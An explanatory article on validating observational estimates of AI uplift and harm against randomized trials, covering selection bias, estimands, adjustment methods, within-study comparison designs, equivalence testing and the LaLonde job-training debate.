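# Checking observational estimates of AI uplift and harm against randomized trials

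## What does it mean to check an observational estimate against a trial?

Checking an observational estimate against a randomized controlled trial means estimating the same effect with both methods and measuring how much the results differ. In the trial, researchers randomly assign who receives something, then use the later difference between the two groups to estimate its effect. An observational estimate instead uses data in which people chose for themselves whether to receive it, or a manager chose for them. The trial's result serves as the randomized benchmark.

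AI researchers often call the effect they are estimating "uplift", meaning the change in what a person achieves with AI compared with what the same person would achieve without it. The term covers ordinary work, such as a programmer finishing more tasks, and misuse, such as a novice getting further with a dangerous biological protocol. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 such studies. Six of the studies dealt mainly with biology or biological risk, and seven involved some attempt to estimate how much AI could help an attacker in the worst case. Uplift is calculated the same way for ordinary work and misuse, but real attackers do not volunteer for studies, so researchers recruit students or professionals instead. Paskov and colleagues point out that the name "uplift" is slightly unfortunate because some of these studies find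 no gain.

All but one of those 16 studies were randomized trials, but most other evidence about what AI does to people does not come from such trials. Much of it comes from surveys and from usage logs, which are a provider's records of what people do with its system. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sampled conversations every day for its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) and linked usage to the survey answers of about 9,700 people. Anthropic warns that these people do not represent the general population. It invited a random sample of Claude users but left out infrequent users, and some of those invited may have been more likely than others to answer. Roughly 30 percent of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which make up 4 percent of US employment.

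Employers' own records are another source. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Some companies also release a tool in stages, so an analyst can compare the teams that have it with the teams still waiting. One of the experts in the interviews thought researchers underused these staggered rollouts. The comparison is most reliable when something like server capacity or geography sets the order, and much less reliable when the most eager teams get the tool first. Evidence of harm often consists of incident reports, which describe particular cases in which someone used an AI system and something bad followed. These reports usually don't count the users who came to no harm, and they cannot show what would have happened to the same person without the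 system.

### The outcome nobody observes

That last gap, the missing "without", affects every form of evidence on the list. Researchers usually reason about it using the potential outcomes framework, which Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, trace to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on experiments and Donald Rubin's 1974 extension to other data. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if they use the tool and Y(0) if they do not use it over the same period. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two outcomes occurs, so nobody can observe the effect on any individual, and a study has to fill in the missing outcome from other people or other times.

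Suppose a firm lets its staff choose whether to use an AI assistant. Users close 12 tasks a week and non-users close 8, a difference of 4 tasks, or 50 percent. But the users were already faster and would have closed 11 tasks without the assistant, so it adds only 1 task a week for them. The other 3 tasks are selection bias, the part of the difference that would exist even if the assistant did nothing.

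The split holds in any data set. Take the raw difference, then subtract and add back the users' average Y(0):

(users' average outcome − non-users' average outcome) = (users' average Y(1) − users' average Y(0)) + (users' average Y(0) − non-users' average Y(0))

In the example, 12 − 8 = (12 − 11) + (11 − 8). The first bracket on the right is the effect on users, and the second is the selection bias. The firm's records contain the 12 and the 8 but not the 11, which both brackets depend on.

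Selection bias can also make a helpful treatment look harmful. *Potential Outcomes Causal Model*, a chapter of the textbook *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*, gives an example with ten imaginary cancer patients. Their doctor knows how long each would live after surgery and after chemotherapy, and always picks the better option. Across all ten, surgery would add 0.6 years of life on average. But the five surgery patients live 7 years on average and the five chemotherapy patients 7.4, so surgery appears to shorten life by 0.4 years. Surgery actually added an average of 4.4 years for the patients who had it. They would have done badly on chemotherapy, living only 2.6 years on average compared with 7.4 for the other group, which is a selection bias of −4.8 years.

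*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, where an AI assistant suggests replies to customer-service agents. Agents who had lower customer ratings before the study tended to use the assistant more. Comparing heavy users with light users would therefore have wrongly attributed this existing gap in ratings to the assistant.

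Drawing lots removes the bias because the result does not depend on how anyone would have fared. Suppose the firm employs equal numbers of people who would choose the assistant (11 tasks a week without it) and people who would not (8 tasks). A lottery puts both kinds into both groups in about the same proportion, so each group would average about 9.5 tasks without the tool, and the selection-bias bracket comes to roughly zero. The lottery balances traits nobody measured as well as those in the personnel file. Chance can still leave one group a little stronger, but that error shrinks as the groups grow, and a confidence interval allows for it. Selection bias does not shrink as the firm collects more data, so the firm would only estimate the wrong number, 4, more precisely.

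### Four effects that are easy to confuse

Even a perfect observational study can produce a different result from a perfect trial if the two have different estimands. An estimand is the exact quantity a study is designed to estimate, including which effect, on whom, and over what period.

The average effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over everybody, and the effect on the treated is the mean over those who actually use the tool. The two differ when users gain more or less, on average, than non-users would. Suppose half the firm's workers use the assistant and gain 1 task a week, while the other half would gain 3 because they have more to learn from it. The average effect is then 2, and the effect on the treated is 1. Which one matters depends on the decision. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, recommend the effect on the treated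 when today's users resemble everyone likely to use the tool, and the average effect when the plan is to give it to everybody.

Researchers can offer a tool at random but can seldom make people use it. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of the offer, whether or not people use the tool. The complier effect is the effect of use on those who use the tool because the trial offered it to them. It equals the intention-to-treat effect divided by the difference in use between the two groups. Suppose the firm offers its assistant to a random half of the staff, 40 percent of them use it, and nobody in the other half can get it. The half with the offer closes an average of 0.4 more tasks per person each week. The offer did nothing for the 60 percent who didn't use the assistant, so the whole gain comes from the 40 percent who did, and they each gain an average of 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1 task a week.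 If 10 percent of the other half had found the same assistant elsewhere, the difference in use would be 30 percentage points, and the complier effect would be 0.4 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.3 tasks a week.

The division is valid only if the offer affects outcomes through use of the tool alone and doesn't discourage anyone from using it. When the group without the offer has no access to the tool, everyone who uses it does so because of the offer, so the complier effect equals the effect on the treated in the group that received the offer.

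In the Alibaba study, using an AI assistant had a much larger effect than having access to it. The company gave the assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 agents, chosen at random, for four weeks in early 2024. Agents could send its suggestions unchanged, edit them or ignore them. Those with access used a suggestion in 21.5 percent of chats, and 17.9 percent of these agents never used one. Access raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, while going from using suggestions in no chats to using them in every chat raised ratings by 0.184 points. Ni and colleagues found no significant change in the main outcomes for agents who had access but never used a suggestion, which is consistent with access having an effect only through use.

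The effect of use was more than four times the effect of access for the same agents in the same trial. Even a perfectly accurate observational estimate of use would therefore differ greatly from the trial's estimate of access, and a reader might blame selection bias for the gap. Lower-rated agents also improved most, while ratings fell among the top fifth, so the effect on people who would choose the assistant probably differs from the effect of imposing it on everyone.

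### Adjusting for measured differences

When AI use isn't randomly assigned, analysts try to make users and non-users comparable by adjusting for what they know about them. Two conditions have to hold. The first, unconfoundedness, is that among people alike on the measured variables, whether someone uses the tool is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. (For the effect on the treated, it only has to be unrelated to how they would have fared without the tool.) The second, overlap, is that people of every measured type include both users and non-users.

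Suppose the firm in the example has 100 users and 100 non-users, and also knows who is experienced:

| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff | 80 people, 13 tasks a week | 20 people, 12 tasks a week |
| New staff | 20 people, 8 tasks a week | 80 people, 7 tasks a week |
| Average | 12 tasks a week | 8 tasks a week |

The difference within each row is 1. The raw difference is 4 because most users are experienced and most non-users are new. If the two groups differ only in experience, unconfoundedness holds and 1 is the right answer. Overlap also holds, since both rows contain users and non-users. If all the experienced staff had used the assistant, there would be no experienced non-users to compare them with, and any estimate for them would be extrapolated from new staff. Analysts often handle this by trimming, which means dropping the people who have no counterpart, so the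 estimate applies to a narrower group.

The standard methods are different routes to that 1.

- **Regression adjustment** models how the outcome depends on the measured variables, and uses the model to predict what users would have done without the tool. Here it predicts 12 tasks for the experienced and 7 for the new, an average of 11 for the users.
- **Matching** pairs each user with a non-user who looks the same. With many variables exact twins run out, so analysts often match on the propensity score, the probability of exposure given everything measured. In the table it is 0.8 for experienced staff and 0.2 for new staff.
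- **Weighting** uses the same score to rebalance the non-users. Each experienced non-user counts four times (0.8 ÷ 0.2) and each new one a quarter (0.2 ÷ 0.8), so the 20 and the 80 turn into 80 and 20, the same mix as among users. Their weighted average is 11.
- **Doubly robust estimation** starts from the regression's predictions and corrects them with a weighted average of the errors they make among non-users. In large samples the answer is right if either the outcome model or the propensity model is right, even when the other is wrong.

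Difference-in-differences instead compares how much each group changed over time. It needs a pretest, a measurement of the outcome taken before exposure. Suppose the future users closed 10.5 tasks a week last year and the others closed 7.5. The users have since gained 1.5 and the others 0.5, so the estimate is again 1. The method cancels any fixed difference between the groups, measured or not, but it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Wilmers and colleagues found that the same employees produced more as they adopted AI. Comparing employees with themselves also removes fixed differences between people, but the gain could still reflect something else that changed in the same months, such as growing experience or an easier project.

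### Why the benchmark has to come from outside

Now suppose that, at each level of experience, the people who chose the assistant were also more driven, which the firm never recorded, and would have closed 0.6 more tasks than the non-users even without the assistant. The true effect on users is then 0.4. The numbers in the table stay the same, so regression, matching, weighting and doubly robust estimation all still give 1. Difference-in-differences would catch the error if the users had also been more driven last year, because the pretest would reflect it, but not if they had pulled ahead only recently.

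Adjustment methods estimate the difference in outcomes between users and non-users who look alike on the recorded variables. Imbens and Xu distinguish this difference, which can be estimated from data, from the causal effect, which equals it only under unconfoundedness. They find that once overlap is good, modern methods tend to give similar answers whether or not those answers are causal, so a stable result across ten estimators is weak evidence that any of them is right. Analysts can inspect overlap, but they can't directly confirm unconfoundedness, because it concerns outcomes that never happened. They do have partial checks, such as a placebo test, which runs the same analysis on an outcome the tool cannot have affected, like output from the year before adoption. An "effect" on that outcome is a warning about the main estimate, and finding none is reassuring but does not prove that the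 estimate is sound.

A forecaster eventually learns whether the forecast was right, but someone who estimates a causal effect typically does not, as Young and Dillon note, because the outcome that would settle the matter never occurs. The firm could wait ten years and still not know whether its users would have closed 11 tasks or 11.6. A lottery among comparable staff, over the same weeks and with the same measure of output, would give it an estimate that does not rest on unconfoundedness. Researchers can then compare the two estimates in a within-study comparison to see how far off the adjusted figure was.

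## How is such a comparison run, and when do two estimates agree?

Wong and Steiner's *Designs of Empirical Evaluations of Nonexperimental Methods in Field Settings* (2018) describes the traditional within-study comparison as one where the randomized and nonrandomized studies share a target population. Researchers can draw the nonrandomized participants from several sources, and the choice determines what besides selection bias can make the two estimates differ.

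### Replacing the trial's control group

The oldest version, which the economist Robert LaLonde introduced in a 1986 study of job training, starts from a finished trial. The researcher keeps the treated group but replaces the randomized controls with people from another data set, such as a national survey. The researcher then estimates the treatment's effect, adjusting for measured differences between the two groups, and treats the gap between this estimate and the trial's own as the measure of selection bias.

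In *Lurking inferential monsters?*, Weidmann and Miratrix (2019) ran this kind of comparison for 14 programs in English primary schools, from online maths tutoring to chess lessons. For each school in a trial's control group, they found a similar school outside the trials, matching on past results, pupils' backgrounds, budgets, staffing and neighborhood. Almost all pupils in England sit the same tests at the end of primary school, so both groups of schools had the same outcome measure.

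They did not need the treated schools at all. Write T, C and O for the average outcomes of the treated group, the trial's controls and the outsiders:

observational estimate − trial estimate = (T − O) − (T − C) = C − O

The treated group cancels out, so the estimated bias is the difference between two groups that both went without the program. The design therefore tests whether outsiders' outcomes are a good estimate of what the treated group's outcomes would have been without the program.

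The comparison cannot isolate why the controls (C) and outsiders (O) differ. Weidmann and Miratrix point out that a lottery decided who got the program within each trial, so a systematic difference between controls and outsiders has to come from whatever brought schools into the trial. They argue that this resembles the ordinary decision to adopt a program, partly because 13 of the 14 trials guaranteed the control schools a version of it later. The resemblance could be weaker for an AI tool if the people who volunteer for a trial are unlike those who buy a subscription. Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008), in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?*, add that other researchers have often measured the outsiders at a different site or time, or with a different version of the test. One trial with one outside group gives no way to separate those differences from selection.

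### Randomizing people to a lottery or a free choice

Shadish and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a second lottery. Suppose a firm recruits 800 employees, records their current output, and randomly assigns half to a lottery arm and half to a choice arm. In the lottery arm, a second random draw determines who gets the AI assistant. In the choice arm, people decide for themselves. Everyone does the same kind of work over the same weeks, and the firm scores it in the same way. Because employees were assigned to the arms at random, both arms contain the same kinds of people, so the raw results can differ only because of selection bias or chance. The analyst then adjusts the choice arm's results for the recorded variables and checks how much bias remains.

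This is the cleanest of the designs, but it is hard to run outside a laboratory. Shadish and colleagues used short lessons in mathematics or vocabulary, which nearly every student completed. In an earlier field study they discuss, almost two-thirds of participants refused the arm they were randomly assigned. With that much refusal, the comparison tests how the analysis handles missing people as well as how it adjusts for selection. The design also covers only people who agree to let a lottery decide whether they get a choice, and they may choose differently from people who download a tool unprompted.

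Some medical trials have a looser version, with a preference arm for patients who decline randomization. Keele, O'Neill and Grieve (2020), in *Comparing the Performance of Statistical Adjustment Methods By Recovering the Experimental Benchmark*, used REFLUX, a British study of surgery and medication for acid reflux. In REFLUX, 357 patients accepted randomization, and 453 declined and chose a treatment. Both arms drew on the same 21 hospitals in the same years, with the same eligibility rules, outcomes and follow-up, so differences in site, time or measurement can't explain a gap between the two estimates. But patients chose whether to be randomized, so the estimates could also differ because those who decline respond differently to surgery.

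### Using two separate samples

The trial and the observational data often come from unrelated projects, such as a trial at one company and usage logs from another. *Randomized trials and their observational emulations* (Dahabreh, Steingrimsson and colleagues, 2022) sets out the logic for comparing them. The analyst designs the observational study to emulate the trial, with the same eligibility rules, treatments and outcomes, and estimates the effect after the usual adjustments. The analyst then uses the trial to predict the effect in the emulation's population and compares that prediction with the observational estimate.

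That prediction step matters whenever the tool helps some people more than others. Suppose an assistant adds 3 tasks a week for new staff and 1 for experienced staff. A trial in which 80 percent of participants are new would find an average gain of 2.6 tasks. An observational study in which 20 percent are new would find 1.4, even with no selection bias. Reweighting the trial's results to the observational study's mix of staff gives 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, which matches the observational estimate.

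Reweighting adds the assumption that, among people alike on the measured variables, taking part in the trial is unrelated to how they would fare with or without the tool. Dahabreh and colleagues show that if this holds, and the trial and the data are otherwise in order, a gap larger than chance points to a failure of the observational analysis, such as an unmeasured difference between users and non-users. If the assumption fails, a sound observational estimate can disagree with the trial. Analysts cannot tell from the data which has happened. A close match does not prove the observational estimate right, since errors can offset one another, but Dahabreh and colleagues think it reasonable to take one as a sign that nothing is grossly wrong. They say they would find a match convincing if the emulation followed a protocol close to the trial's, used rich data, and had the same estimand and comparable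 methods.

### What makes the comparison fair

All three designs can produce a gap between the observational and trial estimates that is not caused by selection bias. This happens most easily when the estimands differ, for example when comparing an observational estimate of the effect of using the Alibaba assistant with the trial's estimate of the effect of having access to it.

Two estimates with the same name can still measure different things. In REFLUX many patients switched treatment, so Keele and colleagues compared intention-to-treat effects in the randomized and preference arms, grouping patients by the treatment they were first assigned or chose. In the trial, 67 of the 178 patients assigned to surgery ended up on medication, and 10 of the 179 assigned to medication had surgery, so assignment to surgery raised the share having it by 57 percentage points. In the preference arm, 43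 of 261 switched away from surgery and 6 of 192 switched to it, a difference of 80 points. Even if surgery helped everyone equally, the preference arm would show an effect about 40 percent larger. *Replicating Experimental Impact Estimates With Nonexperimental Methods* deals with a related mismatch. When some controls get the treatment anyway, the trial's standard estimate covers only compliers, while the observational estimate covers everyone treated.

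The two studies should also cover the same population, measure the outcome in the same way and follow people over the same period. If an assistant slows its users down for two weeks while they learn it and speeds them up afterwards, a two-week trial and a log from the sixth month will give different estimates even if both are correct.

Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, estimated how much such mismatches matter in medicine. They took 29 drug trials that a project called RCT-DUPLICATE had emulated with insurance claims. The gaps between trials and emulations varied 1.9 times as much as chance would produce. Three features of the trials accounted for nearly all of the excess:

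- treatment began in hospital, which claims data do not record
- patients had to stop certain existing drugs on entering the trial
- the drug took a long time to work, and patients in ordinary care often stopped taking it too soon

Once Heyard and colleagues accounted for these three features, the ratio fell to about 1.0. They chose their model from 1,024 candidates using only 29 pairs, so the same features may not be the ones that matter elsewhere. But the result is a good reason to compare the designs of a trial and a database study before attributing a gap between them to selection bias.

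The trial has to be sound as well. If a fifth of its control group uses the assistant without reporting it, an effect of 1 task a week shows up as 0.8, and an accurate observational estimate looks too high.

Finally, whoever analyzes the observational data should not know the trial's result. Keele and colleagues applied more than 20 adjustment methods to the preference arm and found that performance varied widely. An analyst who knew the trial's result could report only the method that came closest to it, which would make observational data look far more reliable than they are. Weidmann and Miratrix guarded against this by fixing their matching procedure before estimating bias, though they had first tried several methods on the chess trial. Many studies do not take this precaution. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*,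 reviewed 49 medical studies containing 106 pairs of a trial and its emulation, and only 17 of the studies had publicly registered a protocol.

### Deciding whether the estimates agree

Two estimates of the same effect are almost never identical, so researchers need a criterion for when they agree, preferably one chosen beforehand. In *Correspondence Measures for Assessing Replication Success*, Steiner, Sheehan and Wong distinguish criteria based on the studies' conclusions from criteria based on the distance between their estimates. Using data from a large replication project, they show that whether two studies count as agreeing often depends on the criterion.

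Suppose an observational study finds that an assistant raises output by 0.20 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.03. A trial on different people finds 0.12, with a standard error of 0.05. The researchers set a tolerance of 0.10 in advance, because a smaller error in either direction would not change what they do with the assistant.

The simplest criterion is whether both estimates have the same sign and statistical significance. These two meet it, since both are positive and they lie 6.7 and 2.4 standard errors from zero. But they would also meet it if the observational estimate were 0.60. Good methods can also fail this criterion, because two perfect replications, each with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, would match on significance only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

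Another option is to look at the size of the difference. The observational estimate is 0.08 higher than the trial's, or two-thirds larger. That would fail the 20 percent limit that Wang and colleagues use as one of their criteria for medical ratios. The estimate would pass another of their criteria, which requires it to fall inside the trial's 95 percent confidence interval, here 0.02 to 0.22. A less precise trial has a wider interval, which makes this second criterion easier to pass.

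A difference test takes the uncertainty of both estimates into account. It divides the difference by its standard error:

SE of the difference = √(SE² of observational estimate + SE² of trial estimate − 2 × covariance)

The covariance measures how much the chance errors in the two estimates move together. It is zero when the samples are separate and usually positive when the estimates share a treated group, because an unusually strong treated group raises both. If the estimates are plain differences between group averages, the covariance equals the squared standard error of the treated group's average. For example, if the averages for the treated group, the controls and the outsiders each have a standard error of 0.03, each estimate has a standard error of 0.042. An analyst who treated the estimates as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.06 for their difference, but the correct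 figure is 0.042 because the treated group's average cancels out. With the larger figure, the analyst could mistake a real bias for chance. For more complicated adjustments, analysts can resample the data many times, recompute both estimates each time, and measure how much the difference varies.

In the example, the samples are independent, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.03² + 0.05²) = 0.058 and z is 0.08 ÷ 0.058, or about 1.4. This is well below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the difference is not statistically significant.

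This result does not show that the estimates agree. The starting assumption in a difference test is that there is no difference, and a small or noisy study often provides too little evidence to reject it. In an equivalence test, the starting assumption is that the true difference is at least as large as the tolerance, and the estimates count as equivalent only if the data rule that out in both directions. Researchers check this by seeing whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the tolerance. (The level is 90 percent because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5 percent error rate.) In the example, the interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.18. Its upper end is beyond 0.10, so the researchers have not shown agreement either.

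Steiner and Wong (2018), in *Assessing Correspondence Between Experimental and Nonexperimental Estimates in Within-Study Comparisons*, recommend running both tests together. Their combined "correspondence test" has four possible outcomes:

| | Equivalence shown | Equivalence not shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Difference not significant** | Equivalence | Indeterminacy |
| **Difference significant** | Trivial difference | Difference |

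A trivial difference is real but too small to matter, which can happen when both studies are very large. The result in the example is indeterminate.

### Noisy benchmarks

More observational data would help little in this example, because most of the uncertainty comes from the trial. Suppose there were no bias. The 90 percent interval extends 0.096 on either side of the observed difference, so it would fit within the tolerance only if that difference were within 0.004 of zero. The chance of showing equivalence is therefore about 6 percent, and an infinitely large observational study would raise it to only 28 percent. Raising it to 80 percent by enlarging the trial instead would mean cutting the trial's standard error from 0.05 to about 0.016, which takes roughly nine times as many participants.

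The difference test is weak here as well. If the true bias were 0.12, as large as the trial's estimated effect, the test would miss it nearly half the time. In *Assessing the Correspondence of Results in Replication Studies*, Steiner and Wong (2019) likewise concluded from simulations that both studies in a comparison need considerably more statistical power than researchers normally plan for in a single study. They suspect that many past replication efforts would be indeterminate.

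Two estimates that differ widely can still count as agreeing when they are imprecise. *Target trial emulation studies in oncology* lists a trial with an effect ratio of 0.61 (95 percent interval 0.33 to 1.11), where 1 means no effect. The emulation's ratio was 1.11 (0.82 to 1.51), which is 1.8 times as large and on the opposite side of 1. The review counts the pair as agreeing on all three of its criteria because neither result was significant, the emulation's estimate is at the upper limit of the trial's wide interval, and the standardized difference of 1.90 is just below the 1.96 cutoff.

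High agreement rates need careful interpretation, because imprecise studies can pass a difference test even when their estimates are uncorrelated. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the trial and emulation estimates in 79 percent of their 106 pairs, but the correlation between the estimates was a moderate 0.58. Among the 62 pairs whose designs matched more closely, 87 percent had no significant difference and the correlation was 0.83. The increase in correlation is more informative than the increase in the agreement rate.

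Pooling many comparisons can help when each one is too imprecise to detect bias. The school trials that Weidmann and Miratrix used could typically detect effects of about 0.2 standard deviations, so any single comparison could have missed a substantial bias. They estimated bias for three subjects in each of the 14 programs, and only 3 of the 42 estimates differed significantly from zero. They then combined all 42 in a model that separates real variation in bias from sampling noise, and estimated the typical size of the bias at 0.03 standard deviations. They report the average size regardless of direction because positive and negative biases could otherwise cancel.

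The same cancellation can happen inside a single study. If an observational estimate is 0.15 too high for new staff and 0.15 too low for experienced staff, and the groups are equally large, the overall average matches the trial exactly. A firm that used the study to decide who should get the assistant would still be misled. In *Detecting critical treatment effect bias in small subgroups*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2024) developed a test for bias within subgroups that allows a tolerance. The test gives a lower bound on the largest bias in any subgroup. They compare that bound with a critical value, such as the smallest bias that would explain away the estimated effect in the group of interest, and discard the observational conclusion if the bound is higher.

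A low bound does not show that the study is unbiased, however. Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* that when effects vary between people, a trial can falsify a set of observational estimates but cannot, in general, validate them for every type of person. However large the trial, the bias could be enormous for some very narrow type, such as staff with between 41.00 and 41.01 months of experience, and the trial would probably include nobody of that type to reveal it. Analysts can still run an equivalence test on a single average effect, but to validate individual estimates they have to assume that bias changes gradually between similar people. Fawkes and colleagues build this assumption into their own method.

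## Why did the first comparison, on job training, go so badly?

The first within-study comparison went badly because the people used in place of the trial's control group were very different from those in the trial, and the data recorded too little about either group to adjust for the differences. *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) used a trial of the National Supported Work Demonstration, a US employment program of the mid-1970s. The program guaranteed jobs for 9 to 18 months to women on long-term welfare, former drug addicts, ex-offenders and high school dropouts. Participants worked in crews of three to five and met regularly with a counselor, then had to find ordinary work. The organization running the program chose participants at random from qualified applicants, and the rest got no help from it.

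LaLonde analyzed men and women separately. In 1978, after the program, the 297 male trainees earned an average of $5,976 and the 425 male controls earned $5,090, in 1982 dollars. The trial's estimate for men was therefore a gain of $886 a year, with a standard error of $476. For women, the estimate was a gain of $851 in 1979, with a standard error of $307, based on 600 trainees and 585 controls.

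LaLonde then replaced the controls with people from two national surveys: the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), which follows the same households from year to year, and the Current Population Survey (CPS), matched to Social Security earnings records. The men in these surveys had much better jobs than the trainees. In 1975 the trainees had earned $3,066 on average, compared with $13,650 for the CPS men and $19,056 for the PSID men. Imbens and Xu report that 87 percent of the PSID men were married, compared with 17 percent of the trainees.

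These are LaLonde's estimates of the program's effect on men's earnings, using the methods economists relied on at the time:

| Method | Trial controls | PSID men | CPS men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference in 1978 earnings | $886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | $798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| Adjusted for these and 1975 earnings | $802 | −$2,119 | −$1,102 |
| Adjusted for everything recorded | $662 | −$1,228 | −$805 |
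| Difference-in-differences | $847 | $425 | $1,714 |
| Difference-in-differences, adjusted for age | $856 | −$749 | $195 |

The choice of method makes little difference when the trainees are compared with the trial's own controls, but most of the estimates that use men from survey data instead imply that the program lowered its trainees' earnings.

Difference-in-differences comes closest, but its estimate is still too high. Between 1975 and 1978 the trainees' earnings rose by $2,910 and the CPS men's by $1,196, which gives an estimate of $1,714. But the trial's controls gained $2,063 over the same years without any program. They were younger than the CPS men, and people often apply for training after a run of bad luck, so their earnings dip beforehand (the "Ashenfelter dip") and then partly recover whether or not they are trained. In the same way, an AI assistant would look better than it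 is if workers started using it after an unusually slow month.

LaLonde also tried narrower comparison groups, such as men in the surveys who were out of work. Across all six comparison groups of men, the estimates that adjusted for every recorded variable ranged from −$1,228 to $1,466. A more elaborate method also modeled who joins the program and allowed unmeasured traits to affect both joining and earnings. Its estimates were usually closer to the trial's, but for men they still ranged from −$1,333 to $213, depending on the survey and on which variables LaLonde assumed to affect joining but not earnings.

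### Checks that pointed the wrong way

The wide range of estimates was a problem because an analyst without a trial could not reliably tell which ones to believe. The usual check was whether trainees and the comparison group, after adjustment, had earned the same before the program. LaLonde found two groups of women for whom this check would have misled the analyst.

The first group consisted of 173 PSID women who had received welfare in 1975. Adjusting for age, schooling and race gave an effect of $870, $19 from the trial's. But the same adjustment left a gap of about $1,500 between the trainees' and the comparison group's earnings before the program, so a careful economist would have rejected the estimate. The second group was the 118 of those women who were also not working in 1976. They had earned $937 in 1975, almost the same as the trainees' $895, and every method gave an effect of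 roughly $3,000. These estimates passed the check on earlier earnings and agreed with one another, but were about $2,100 too high.

Calónico and Smith (2015) offer a likely reason in *The Women of the National Supported Work Demonstration*. The trial began randomly assigning women in January 1976, and LaLonde chose the second comparison group partly by whether its members were working after that date, which is an outcome. Picking women who were out of work then probably selected those with the worst prospects. In 1979 they earned $1,602, while the trial's controls earned $3,819.

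LaLonde's data on the women had been lost, so Calónico and Smith rebuilt them from the raw files. They could not reproduce the PSID comparison groups exactly (their largest had 679 women and LaLonde's had 595), but with theirs, regression on demographics and 1975 earnings gave estimates within $200 of the trial's. So at least some of the women's bad results depended on how LaLonde had assembled the comparison groups. The argument over the men's results went on much longer.

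### The dispute over the men

Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, thought the men's data could give better estimates with a longer earnings history and a stricter choice of comparison men. One year of past earnings cannot show whether a man always earns little or just had a bad year. They therefore kept only the men whose 1974 earnings they could establish, 185 trainees and 260 controls. The trial's effect in this subsample was $1,794, about twice LaLonde's figure.

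Dehejia and Wahba then estimated each man's propensity score, here the probability that he was a trainee rather than a survey respondent. They discarded the survey men who scored lower than every trainee, which removed 12,611 of the 15,992 CPS men and 1,333 of the 2,490 PSID men. They matched each trainee to the remaining man with the closest score, using some men several times, so 119 CPS men or 56 PSID men replaced the controls. The estimates were $1,582 with the CPS and $1,691 with the PSID, whereas regression on the full surveys gave $972 and $731.

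The extra year of earnings mattered a great deal for the PSID estimates. When Dehejia and Wahba left it out and compared men in bands of similar scores, the estimates from the PSID and its subgroups fell to between −$1,023 and $482, while those from the CPS stayed between $1,234 and $1,588. Dehejia and Wahba pointed out that an analyst who had no trial could take such a disagreement as a sign that something was missing from the data.

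The economists Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd then showed how much Dehejia and Wahba's success depended on their choice of subsample and variables. As Calónico and Smith describe it, the subsample included men with no earnings 13 to 24 months before random assignment whenever they entered the trial, but included men with earnings in that period only if they entered between January and April 1976. Smith and Todd applied Dehejia and Wahba's propensity models to LaLonde's full sample and to a smaller subsample of their own, with 108 trainees. The models failed to recover the trial's result in either.

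Dehejia (2005), in *Practical propensity score matching*, replied that each sample needs its own propensity model, chosen so that trainees and survey men with similar scores also have similar characteristics. He fitted new models, which he chose without looking at later earnings, and then tested how far the estimates moved when he swapped in the models built for the other samples:

| Sample of men | Trial | Models chosen for that sample | Models borrowed from the others |
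|---|---|---|---|
| LaLonde | $886 | $863 to $880 | −$1,419 to $247 |
| Dehejia and Wahba | $1,794 | $1,589 to $1,869 | $1,283 to $1,991 |
| Smith and Todd | $2,717 | $2,705 to $2,711 | −$77 to $1,494 |

Four estimates in the third column came within $25 of the trial's figure, which took some luck. The standard errors in that column range from $817 to $1,474, so even an unbiased method would normally miss by hundreds of dollars. Dehejia concluded from the last column that a careful researcher would accept the estimates for the 1999 subsample and reject those for the other two.

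By this point the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. Dehejia and Wahba had established that a big survey can contain a few dozen people similar enough to replace a trial's controls, and that propensity scores can find them. Smith and Todd had established that this success did not carry over even to other men in the same program. Dehejia argued in the method's defense that researchers can tell when it fails because the estimates become unstable. That warning is useful when it occurs, but the estimate from LaLonde's 118 women was stable and still more than three times too large.

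### Good overlap and wrong answers

Imbens and Xu reanalyzed the 1999 subsample with eleven estimators, from a plain difference in averages to doubly robust methods that use machine learning. On the full PSID data, the estimates other than the plain difference ranged from $4 to $2,420. They then enforced overlap by dropping trainees who had no real counterpart in the survey and pairing each remaining trainee with one man from the survey.

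Getting good overlap with the CPS required dropping 22 of the 185 trainees. The trial's effect for the remaining 163 was $1,911, and all the estimates came out close to it. Good overlap with the PSID required dropping 105 trainees. The trial's effect for the remaining 80 was only $306, and all the estimates were negative, though too imprecise to differ significantly from $306. In LaLonde's original sample of men, which lacks 1974 earnings, most of the methods again agreed fairly well with one another once overlap was good, because they all adjusted for the same variables. But most gave a negative effect, while the trial had found a positive one.

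Even the CPS match looks weaker when the effect is estimated separately for each type of trainee. Imbens and Xu's estimates ranged from −$5,456 to $6,997 with the full CPS data, and from −$345 to $4,149 with the trial's controls. The CPS estimates were too high for the types who gained most and too low for those who gained least, and these errors largely canceled in the average. Trimming the CPS data brought the estimates for each type closer to the trial's, but most estimates from the trimmed PSID data were negative.

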